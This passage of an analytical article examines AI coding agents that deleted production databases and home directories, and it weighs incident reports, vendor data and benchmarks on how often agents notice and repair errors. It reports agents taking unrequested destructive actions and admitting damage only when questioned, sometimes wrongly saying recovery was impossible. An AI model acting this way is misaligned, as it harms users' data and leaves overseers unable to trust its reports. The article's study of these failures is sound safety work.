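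The agent also quoted a rule it said it had broken, which forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Read literally, that rule did not cover the call to Railway, which is not a git command. Crane says that he had configured explicit safety rules, so other rules may have covered it.

Accounts of the recovery differ. Chandler reports that Crane had no definite answer from Railway after more than 30 hours, and that PocketOS resumed work from a three-month-old backup with significant gaps. Crane's team meanwhile rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data. Both accounts may be true if Railway restored the data after PocketOS resumed work from the old backup. Good Morning America quotes Railway's explanation that it keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had only made the backups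 look unavailable.

The agent could not fix this error because only Railway's staff could restore the data. The most it could have done was stop and tell Crane at once, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether it did. Railway has since changed the interface so that deletions take effect after a delay, as they already did in its other tools. The delay gives someone time to cancel a mistaken deletion.

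### Damage done while cleaning up

An agent's attempt to fix a mistake can do more damage than the mistake. Chandler also recounts a March 2026 incident in which Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, was building a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. While trying to delete duplicates it had created by mistake, the agent deleted the production database of the club's course platform. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev had paid for a higher level of support. He then added more backups, daily tests of restoring them, and protection against deletion, none of which involved changing the agent.

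Clean-up was also behind at least two of the complaints that followed the release of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three of them:

- Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he hadn't requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, a helper that carries out part of the job, and the sub-agent deleted files from his home directory. He recovered from his backups.
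- Bruno Lemos posted a message in which the agent wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" and thereby emptied the tables of a live database.
- Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent that was reviewing the work resolved a folder name wrongly and deleted his home directory, and Shumer himself stopped the process.

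OpenAI investigated "a handful" of reports of deletions by Codex. Willison (2026) reproduces the explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer without Auto-review or a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach. The model tried to redefine the `$HOME` variable to create a temporary directory but deleted the real home directory, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake".

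On Mac and Linux computers, `$HOME` points to the user's personal folder, where many programs keep their settings. An agent that needs a temporary place for those settings can point `$HOME` at a temporary folder and delete that folder afterwards. Sottiaux does not explain how the mix-up occurs, but one likely explanation is that the agent runs the deletion in a new command window, where `$HOME` points to the user's real folder again. The deletion command normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the agent gets the same empty result as it would from a harmless clean-up. Most agents in *SecondChance* left this kind of quiet error uncorrected.

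Such errors may be even harder to notice when a sub-agent makes them. A sub-agent often works from a short brief and returns a summary, so the main agent may never see the command that did the damage.

OpenAI promised a post-mortem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, and published a follow-up in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions, and added safety training against destructive behavior. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) adds that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before executing it. These measures all aim to prevent mistaken deletions and would not make an agent more likely to notice or report one that still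 happened.

### Why an explanation on request is weak evidence of noticing

The table shows what the published accounts establish about four of these cases.

| Case | How the agent's admission came about | Information about recovery | Who restored the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Lemkin questioned it | Wrong: "rollback would not work" | Lemkin, from Replit's checkpoints |
| Gemini CLI | Gupta could not find the folder | Wrong: files in an unknown place | Nobody |
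| PocketOS | Crane asked for an explanation | None reported | Railway |
| Kudish | None reported | None reported | Kudish, from his own backups |

None of these accounts shows an agent reporting the damage before the user raised it. In another case, a developer found his whole D drive empty and asked Google's coding tool Antigravity whether he had ever given it permission to delete it. Tom's Hardware reports that the tool discovered the error and apologised only after he asked. A Codex user describes something similar in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. He had asked the agent to remove unnecessary project files, and he realised it was deleting his C: drive when error messages about protected files appeared. He lost about 700 GB.

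An agent that reports a problem unprompted must have noticed it on its own. When a user asks "why is my database gone?", the agent learns that something is wrong and roughly where to look. It can then reread its commands and write an accurate account, even if it was unaware of the problem before the question.

A model can also explain an error it didn't make. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's answer to a user who had lost most of the files on his Mac. Claude read the user's log of a Claude Code session and found a deletion command that listed project folders and then `~/`, the symbol for the home directory. The explanation was correct, but it shows only that the model can read a log, not whether the Claude Code agent noticed the deletion at the time.

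The reasons agents give are even weaker evidence than their descriptions of events. A language model explaining a disaster can write "I panicked" because people write that in such situations, whether or not anything like panic affected its choice of command. It may also accept more blame than the record supports, since models tend to agree with an angry user. The PocketOS agent may have done this when it quoted a rule about git commands.

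A message or change of course from the agent would be evidence of self-correction if it came before the user complained. Lemos's screenshot might qualify, but eWeek doesn't say whether he had asked first. In OpenAI's case summaries for Sol, the model acknowledged a possible loss "later", so it's also unclear whether the user had asked first.

### Who publishes an incident, and why

People write about an agent that destroyed a database, but hardly anyone writes about one that enabled the wrong setting, switched it off two steps later and mentioned this in its summary. Let $q$ be the share of mistakes that agents repair, $g_r$ the chance that somebody publishes a repaired mistake and $g_d$ the chance that somebody publishes one with lasting damage. The share of published incidents that show a repair is then

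$$\frac{q\,g_r}{q\,g_r + (1-q)\,g_d}.$$

Most published incidents could show lasting damage even if agents usually repair their mistakes. As an invented example, suppose agents repair 90% of their mistakes, and one in 100 lasting losses becomes public but only one in 10,000 repairs does. Only about 8% of published incidents would then show a repair.

Published cases also don't show how often agents go wrong, because the total number of runs is unknown. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The centre found an increase in cases, but this could come from worse behavior, more use or more attention.

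Reports of trouble-free use have the same weakness. AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026) describes how a programmer ran coding agents for five months without approving their actions, and none of them deleted anything he hadn't asked them to delete. If he started ten sessions a day, he had about 1,500 without a loss, and a common statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) puts the upper limit for the true rate at about one in 500. A rate of one in 10,000 would also fit his experience, but it would produce 100 losses a day in a product with a million daily sessions. He suspects that vague instructions cause most of the disasters, but they can't explain every case if Lemkin had declared a freeze and Crane had written safety rules, as both say they had.

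Those accounts come mostly from one side. The user is upset and may have lost the log along with the files, the company has a reputation to protect, and the agent's own statement has the weaknesses described above. Sometimes even the cause is unclear. In the same *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* thread, another user reports that a friend's Documents folder was found empty in September 2026, on the day the friend first used Codex on a Mac. Codex was running in a sandbox, and its log contains no command that deletes the folder, so the agent may have had nothing to do with it. Users have also reported damage by newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger complains about GPT-6 Sol and puts the cost at more than $10,000, but this is again one person's account.

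### What developers' usage data add

Incident reports don't show how many actions agents take in total, but developers have that data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules kept researchers from reading the records. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

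The 0.8% covers actions of all kinds, most of them presumably correct, so it is not a rate of damage. Irreversible calls can also add up over a long run. If every call had the same independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a $1 - 0.992^{100}$, or about 55%, chance of containing at least one. In reality, such calls probably cluster in certain jobs, so most coding runs may have none and a customer-service run may have several. The classification also depends on what is visible in the call. The deletion at PocketOS would have looked irreversible, but Railway had another copy. A deletion inside a project folder looks harmless even if the folder was the user's only copy.

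Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Yet experienced users let it work without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic suggests this is because users shift, as they gain experience, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

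The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. If that share is the same for new and experienced users, such interruptions occur in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. This is a loose upper limit on how often users stop the agent to correct a mistake, because some of these interruptions may only supply missing context, which isn't an error by the agent. The figure excludes mistakes that users discover after the agent has finished.

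When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Anthropic's list of five common reasons does not include Claude reporting its own error. This is only weak evidence that admissions are rare, because the list is incomplete and an agent can admit an error in its final summary without stopping to ask anything. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026 and predate the models involved in most of these incidents.

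OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review checked the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

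These refusals are near misses, so nothing needed undoing, and a refusal is easy to notice. The snapshot also doesn't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer approved. Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented test cases in which an agent went too far. It doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still ruin the files it is allowed to edit.

Trębacz and colleagues warned in April that constant requests for approval drive users to switch on full access, where neither the sandbox nor a reviewer can block a command. In July, Sottiaux identified full access as the most common setting in the cases where agents deleted home directories.

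## How recovery changes the rate of lasting damage

To measure how often agents repair their mistakes, researchers have to go through whole runs, including successful ones, and trace what happened after each error. Incident reports can't show this because people rarely publish the mistakes that agents repaired. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs this way and found 1,403 errors, 725 (52%) of which the agents resolved without outside help.

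### Errors and recoveries in whole runs

Their dataset, ReInBench, uses runs that others had already recorded. Of these, 986 are attempts at OSWorld's desktop tasks by agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The other 273 are attempts at web tasks by an agent based on GPT-5. Nobody inserted faults or told the agents about their errors.

Duan and colleagues define an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure, including wrong tool calls, misread instructions, unfounded assumptions and repeated actions that make no progress. In one run, an agent searching for a flight on Delta Air Lines' website clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem one step later and reopened the site three steps after that. An agent that keeps switching between two product pages when it already knows which product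 to choose has also made an error, and it recovers when it makes the choice.

Two models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently marked the errors in each run. Three researchers then checked every mark and went through the whole run again when the models disagreed. They could see the models' labels while checking, which may have swayed them. They could also have missed errors that neither model marked.

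Agents resolved 54.8% of the 1,202 errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of the 201 errors on web tasks. The gap doesn't show that web errors are harder to resolve, because a different model made them and the web records contain no screenshots, which makes a recovery harder to confirm.

When agents recovered from an error, they took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. The slowest recoveries took 78 steps on desktop and 48 on web. These figures exclude errors that agents never resolved.

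In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of noticing the error. It carried on with the task, and the problem disappeared along the way. Some of these agents may have noticed without writing it down, but others probably fixed the error by luck or because the next part of the task required it.

### Later errors and finished tasks

Duan and colleagues also asked whether recovering from one error helps an agent with the next. They paired each resolved error with every error that began after it in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents resolved the later error in 76.0% of pairs when both errors were of the same type and in 47.5% when the types differed. When agents resolved both errors in a same-type pair, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of cases.

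Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned. A simpler explanation is that some types of error are easy, so an agent that has resolved one will probably resolve the same type again. Separating these explanations would require knowing how agents handled a repeated error after failing to resolve the earlier one. When the two errors were of different types, the later recovery was at least as fast in 52.5% of cases. Chance alone would give more than half, because the figure includes ties.

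An agent that makes the same error again has also not learned to avoid it.

Agents finished the task more often when they resolved all their errors. Among the 727 runs with errors, they completed the task in 60.0% of those where they resolved every error, 18.0% of those where they resolved some and 20.6% of those where they resolved none. Easy tasks could account for much of this difference, since they make both recovery and completion more likely. Even so, agents seem to benefit only when they resolve every error, because one remaining error can be enough to block the task.

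### Predicting which errors an agent will resolve

If agents resolve half of their errors within a few steps, an outside monitor that intervenes immediately will often interrupt a recovery. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict which errors an agent will recover from. Its input is the task and up to five steps ending with the error. Small classifiers, trained on earlier errors and their outcomes, each estimate whether the agent will recover. A language model also makes a prediction, which affects how much weight each classifier gets.

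On 238 errors from tasks outside the training data, ReCoF's predictions of whether the agent would recover were right 73.8% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.1% for Kimi K2.5. The published scores imply that always predicting recovery would have been right about 56%, 63% and 67% of the time. ReCoF also caught more of the errors that agents never resolved than the language model did by itself. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it caught 75% of them, compared with 57% for the language model.

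Three limitations matter in practice:

- The experimenters told ReCoF at which step the error occurred, so it doesn't detect errors.
- They didn't test whether stepping in on its advice helps, and the critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested predicted failure well but often made agents worse.
- ReCoF may partly have learned which tasks are hard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier predictor got its good score by comparing runs of different tasks. Early in a run, it could hardly tell good runs of the same task from bad ones.

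### From errors to lasting damage

The amount of lasting damage depends on how many errors an agent makes, how many it corrects, and how much harm its failed repairs cause. If $D$ is the lasting damage per run, then

$$D = E\,(1 - s) + A.$$

Here $E$ is the number of errors per run that would leave a harmful effect if nobody corrected them, $s$ is the share that the agent corrects and keeps corrected, and $A$ is the damage per run that its failed repairs add. The share $s$ depends on several steps:

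$$s = f\,\big[\,n\,r + (1-n)\,u\,\big]\,k.$$

- $f$ is the share of errors that are fixable.
- $n$ is the share of fixable errors that the agent notices.
- $r$ is the share of noticed errors that it repairs.
- $u$ is the share of unnoticed errors that its ordinary work happens to correct.
- $k$ is the share of corrections that last until the end of the run.

Because these shares multiply, an agent can be good at every step and still leave many errors in place. Suppose 90% of errors are fixable, and the agent notices 80% of those, repairs 80% of the ones it notices, keeps 90% of its corrections, and never corrects an error by accident. Then $s$ is only 52%. Noticing every error would raise this to 65%.

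Trying to repair errors reduces damage only if $E\,s$ is larger than $A$. In one real case, an agent deleted a production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created. Losing the database was far worse than having the duplicates.

ReInBench gives approximate values for $E$ and $s$. The last column of the table is errors per run multiplied by the share the agent didn't resolve.

| Model | Runs | Errors | Resolved | Errors per run | Share resolved | Unresolved errors per run |
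|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 (web tasks) | 273 | 201 | 66 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about 1.9 times fewer errors per run than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also left a smaller share of its errors unresolved, 34% against 54%, which is another factor of 1.6. Together these give about three times fewer unresolved errors per run, so counting only errors would miss a large part of the improvement.

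The true gap may be larger. Duan and colleagues chose 360 runs from each Claude model, then dropped 56 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 because their annotations were incomplete or inconsistent. If messy runs were harder to annotate, dropping them removed more of the worst runs from the older model than from the newer one.

Kimi K2.5 resolved a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made fewer of them, so it left slightly fewer unresolved, a difference well within chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's higher recovery rate therefore didn't make it the safer of the two.

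The last column could overstate or understate lasting damage in ReInBench. An unresolved error isn't always damage, since an agent that repeats the same actions until it runs out of steps may have changed nothing. One fifth of the runs in which agents resolved none of their errors still passed the task's check, so at least some of those errors probably did no harm. But annotators working from screenshots can miss damage, such as a file that an agent overwrote without any visible sign.

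### Why 52% and 2% can both be right

Agents resolved 52% of their errors in ReInBench but corrected only 2% without help in *SecondChance*, mainly because the two papers measured different kinds of error. Most errors in a whole run are slips that the agent must deal with to finish its task. If it types a city into the address bar, for example, the flight search doesn't happen, and the next screenshot makes this obvious. For *SecondChance*, Dokme and colleagues selected only errors that had changed a stored record and still needed repair, and most of these don't block the rest of the task. An agent can leave roaming on for the wrong phone line and still finish everything else.

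In *SecondChance*, too, the errors that agents corrected without help were mostly ones that affected their task. Among the fixable AppWorld errors, they corrected a wrong value on a record the task was about in 8 of 40 runs. They never corrected an unwanted record elsewhere without help, but did so in 11 of 40 runs with a repair plan. On the Berkeley tasks, they corrected actions on the wrong item in 8 of 48 runs and unwanted changes elsewhere in 1 of 156. These counts are small but fit the idea that agents recover mainly when an error blocks their progress.

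METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found a similar pattern when its researchers read failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action, while the newer model was much better at adapting after a mistake. Agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback.

The two studies also define recovery differently. ReInBench counts an error as resolved when the agent removes either the error or the obstacle it created for the task, so finding another route is enough. *SecondChance* requires the wrong effect itself to be gone. In *SecondChance*, GPT-5.5 completed two thirds of its phone tasks while leaving every wrong setting in place. Many of those runs would probably count as recoveries under ReInBench's definition.

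The models also differ. *SecondChance* used mostly open-weight models, many of them small, and some of its errors were impossible to fix. These differences don't fully explain the gap, because most of the models corrected nothing without a plan even when a fix existed.

An overall recovery rate is therefore a poor guide to how often agents correct the errors that matter most. As an invented example, suppose one in ten of the errors in ReInBench is a quiet change to a stored record, and agents correct 2% of those. To reach the 52% average, they must resolve 57% of the other errors. If a new model resolved 90% of the others, the average would rise to 81%. But at ReInBench's 1.1 errors per run, 1,000 runs would still leave about 109 wrong records, the same number as before.

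### Small error rates over long runs

An agent that makes an error at 1% of its steps has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of getting through 100 steps without one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calculates that the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. The common conclusion that long runs are bound to fail also requires assuming that every error is fatal, that errors are independent, and that all steps are equally risky.

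Recovery weakens the first assumption. If an agent errs at a rate $e$ per step and corrects a share $s$ of its errors, the chance that a run of $N$ steps ends without a lasting error is

$$\big(1 - e\,(1 - s)\big)^{N}.$$

For a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this gives the following results.

| Share of errors corrected | Runs without a lasting error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 2% (as in *SecondChance*) | 37% |
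| 52% (as in ReInBench) | 62% |
| 90% | 90% |

At the recovery rate in ReInBench, the halfway point moves from 69 to about 143 steps. At the rate in *SecondChance*, recovery makes almost no difference. The compounding argument therefore still applies to quiet errors, though it exaggerates the danger from slips.

Agents are more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that on software engineering tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. On computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

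Clustering makes error-free runs more common than the simple calculation suggests. The software figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, only 0.7% of 100-step runs would be error-free. With clustering the share is about 5%, because a run that stays on track faces only the 3% risk at each step. Clustering also means that an agent that has gone wrong once is much more likely to go wrong again, so its first error does more harm than an average one.

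In the same study, the agent never recovered to solve the task in 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5%, the agent never flagged the mistake in its reasoning. These shares depend on language models' judgments. Part of the clustering may come from hard tasks, where an agent is more likely to make a mistake at every step.

Differences between tasks also complicate the third assumption. METR measures an agent by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work explains METR's data. The time horizon would then be a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third as long. METR had found that this 80% horizon was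 four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so success rates fall faster over short tasks and more slowly over long ones than a half-life implies.

Later analyses used a more flexible curve, $S(t) = \exp\{-(t/c)^{\kappa}\}$, where $S(t)$ is the chance of succeeding at a task of length $t$, $c$ is a scale and $\kappa$ is the shape. A shape of 1 gives a constant half-life, and a lower value means the failure rate per unit of task length falls as tasks get longer. METR's ratios of four to six correspond to shapes between about 0.63 and 0.82. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis that found shapes of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, and it quotes Ord's own conclusion that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

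*Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that the average risk across tasks can fall with each step even if the risk within each task is constant, because some tasks are riskier than others. The falling risk therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents recover better as they settle into a task. For example, suppose an agent fails at 0.1% of steps on half of its tasks and at 3% of steps on the other half. About 52% of its runs fail in the first 100 steps, but only 14% of the remaining runs fail in the next 100, because nearly all the runs on risky tasks have already failed. Only repeated runs of the same task can show whether the agent's risk falls as it works.

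*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a simple model that includes recovery. A run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$, and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability $r$ or fails permanently with probability $b$. With the illustrative values $q = 3\%$ and $b = 5\%$, the chance that a run hasn't failed after 100 steps depends on $r$ as follows.

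| Chance of recovery per step ($r$) | Runs that have not failed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 50% | 77% |

The paper's conclusion that long-run survival depends mainly on $r$ holds if $q$ and $b$ stay fixed, but preventing errors helps at least as much as improving recovery. Starting from a recovery rate of 10%, doubling it raises survival from 44% to 59%, while halving the error rate raises it to 64%. The model also gives the agent at least one chance to recover from every error, but some errors in *SecondChance* became impossible to fix as soon as the agent made them. Those errors have no contaminated stage, so only prevention helps.

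### A proposed law of recovery

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, claim that a single formula predicts how well agents recover from faulty tools. Their measure, expected recovery regret, is the extra loss an agent suffers compared with the best possible way of recovering. The loss of a run is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\ell_t\right],$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if step $t$ ends with an unresolved tool failure and 0 otherwise, plus a small charge for the text the model used. The factor $\gamma = 0.9$ makes later steps count less.

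Calculating the regret directly requires knowing the best possible behaviour. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu therefore estimate it from an efficiency score

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\mathrm{RR}}{1 + \lambda C},$$

where $\mathrm{RR}$ is the share of successful runs, $C$ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. According to the law, the regret is about $(1 - \mathrm{ES})/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times the gap between the score and 1. They tested this on four sets of tool-use tasks.

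The first four number columns in the table below are their results. The last column subtracts the regret of FORTIFY, their own method and the best one they tested.

| Method | Successful runs | Efficiency score | Predicted regret | Reported regret | Regret relative to FORTIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 38.2% | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 | 5.30 |
| ToolBench | 61.5% | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 | 3.15 |
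| ToolReflect | 69.9% | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 | 2.44 |
| CRITIC | 78.7% | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 1.58 |
| FORTIFY | 94.7% | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 0 |

The formula's predictions differ from the reported regret by 0.5% to 4.2%. However, the paper defines regret as the difference from the best method tested, so the best method should have a regret of zero, but FORTIFY's is 1.87. Either the table omits a better method or the reported numbers don't follow the definition. If FORTIFY is the reference, the prediction is 30% too high for the agent without a recovery method and more than twice the actual value for CRITIC, and the formula can't account for FORTIFY at all. The formula predicts the differences between methods more accurately, with a gap of 5.02 between the first and last rows compared with the reported 5.30.

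The derivation has a similar problem. It treats the gap between the failure rate and $1 - \mathrm{ES}$ as a negligible correction, but for FORTIFY the failure rate is 5.3% and $1 - \mathrm{ES}$ is 18.6%, so the gap makes up most of $1 - \mathrm{ES}$. The appendix also assumes that the expected loss is proportional to $1 - \mathrm{ES}$, which is close to the law itself. Both sides of the formula combine failures and cost, so some agreement between them was likely from the start.

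Even if the law is correct, it is a poor guide to lasting damage. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a failure at step 50 counts about 0.5% as much as one at the first step, so an agent that deletes a database late in a run hardly affects the measure. An unresolved failed search counts as much as an unresolved failed payment. An agent that rereads the customer's record after each change also gets a lower score, since the extra reading uses more text. If it succeeds in 95% of runs and the checks raise its cost from 0.2 to 0.4, its predicted regret rises from 1.4 to 2.1, even if the checks prevent damage the benchmark doesn't measure.

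Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the law doesn't cover how persistent changes build up. They tested only open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their measure may still be useful for comparing how efficiently small agents get past faulty tools.

### How the choice of count can reverse a comparison

The ranking of two agents can change depending on what a test counts. A score based only on the end state doesn't count transient errors. An agent that deletes a live table and restores it ten minutes later gets a perfect score, although customers couldn't use the service in the meantime. The score also depends on what the final check covers. In *SecondChance*, some AppWorld runs passed the task's check with a duplicate payment still in place.

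Counting every error has the opposite weakness, because it treats a slip that the agent fixes one step later like a wrong payment. The share of errors resolved can mislead even more. In ReInBench, an error that comes back after the agent has resolved it counts as a new one. An agent that clicked the wrong field five times, fixed it each time and also made a wrong payment that it never corrected would have resolved 83% of its errors. An agent that made only the wrong payment would have resolved 0%, even though it made fewer mistakes and left the same damage.

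The unit used for the rate matters just as much. Zhuang and colleagues ran seven models on the same 82 engineering assignments, without rollback, and counted the events in each run (model outputs and tool calls). The average ranged from 50.5 events for GPT-5.4 to 337.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows four of the models. A failed assignment isn't the same as damage, but the rates for both are calculated the same way.

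| Model | Assignments failed | Events per assignment | Failures per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 26.8% | 126.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.2% | 324.8 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 312.4 | 2.3 |

GPT-5.4 is the second best of the four models per assignment but by far the worst per event. Kimi K2.5 fails almost twice as many assignments but takes six times as many steps, which makes each step look safer. An agent could therefore improve its per-event safety record by adding harmless steps.

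Slow agents look better when lasting damage is counted per hour. If two agents each do lasting damage in one task out of 200, and one finishes two tasks an hour while the other finishes 20, the faster one does lasting damage ten times as often. This hourly rate matters to someone supervising the agent, while a customer with a single request cares about the rate per task. The rate per action helps decide how many actions a reviewer should check.

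The mix of tasks can also reverse a comparison. This is likely as agents improve, because people give stronger agents longer and harder work. In the invented example below, the newer agent is half as likely as the older one to do damage on a task of either length, but its users give it mostly long tasks.

| Agent | Short tasks | Damage on short tasks | Long tasks | Damage on long tasks | Damage per 1,000 tasks |
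|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 900 | 1% | 100 | 20% | 29 |
| Newer | 300 | 0.5% | 700 | 10% | 71.5 |

The newer agent causes about two and a half times as much damage overall as the older one. A company that looked only at its totals might go back to the older agent and do worse on every kind of task.

The mix of tasks also affects recovery rates. Kimi K2.5 resolved 60.9% of its errors on ReInBench's desktop tasks, five percentage points less than Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the tasks where all three desktop models made errors, it resolved 52.7%, and the gap grew to almost 12 points. Run length also affects how much recovery tools help. Zhuang and colleagues found that rollback helped only modestly on the tasks where agents without it had the shortest runs, and much more on the rest.

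Running both agents on the same tasks shows which one is safer for a given job. It can't show whether the total damage will fall after people switch to the newer agent, because that also depends on how much more work they give it. In the example, the newer agent's damage rate on long tasks would have to fall from 10% to about 4% for total damage not to rise.
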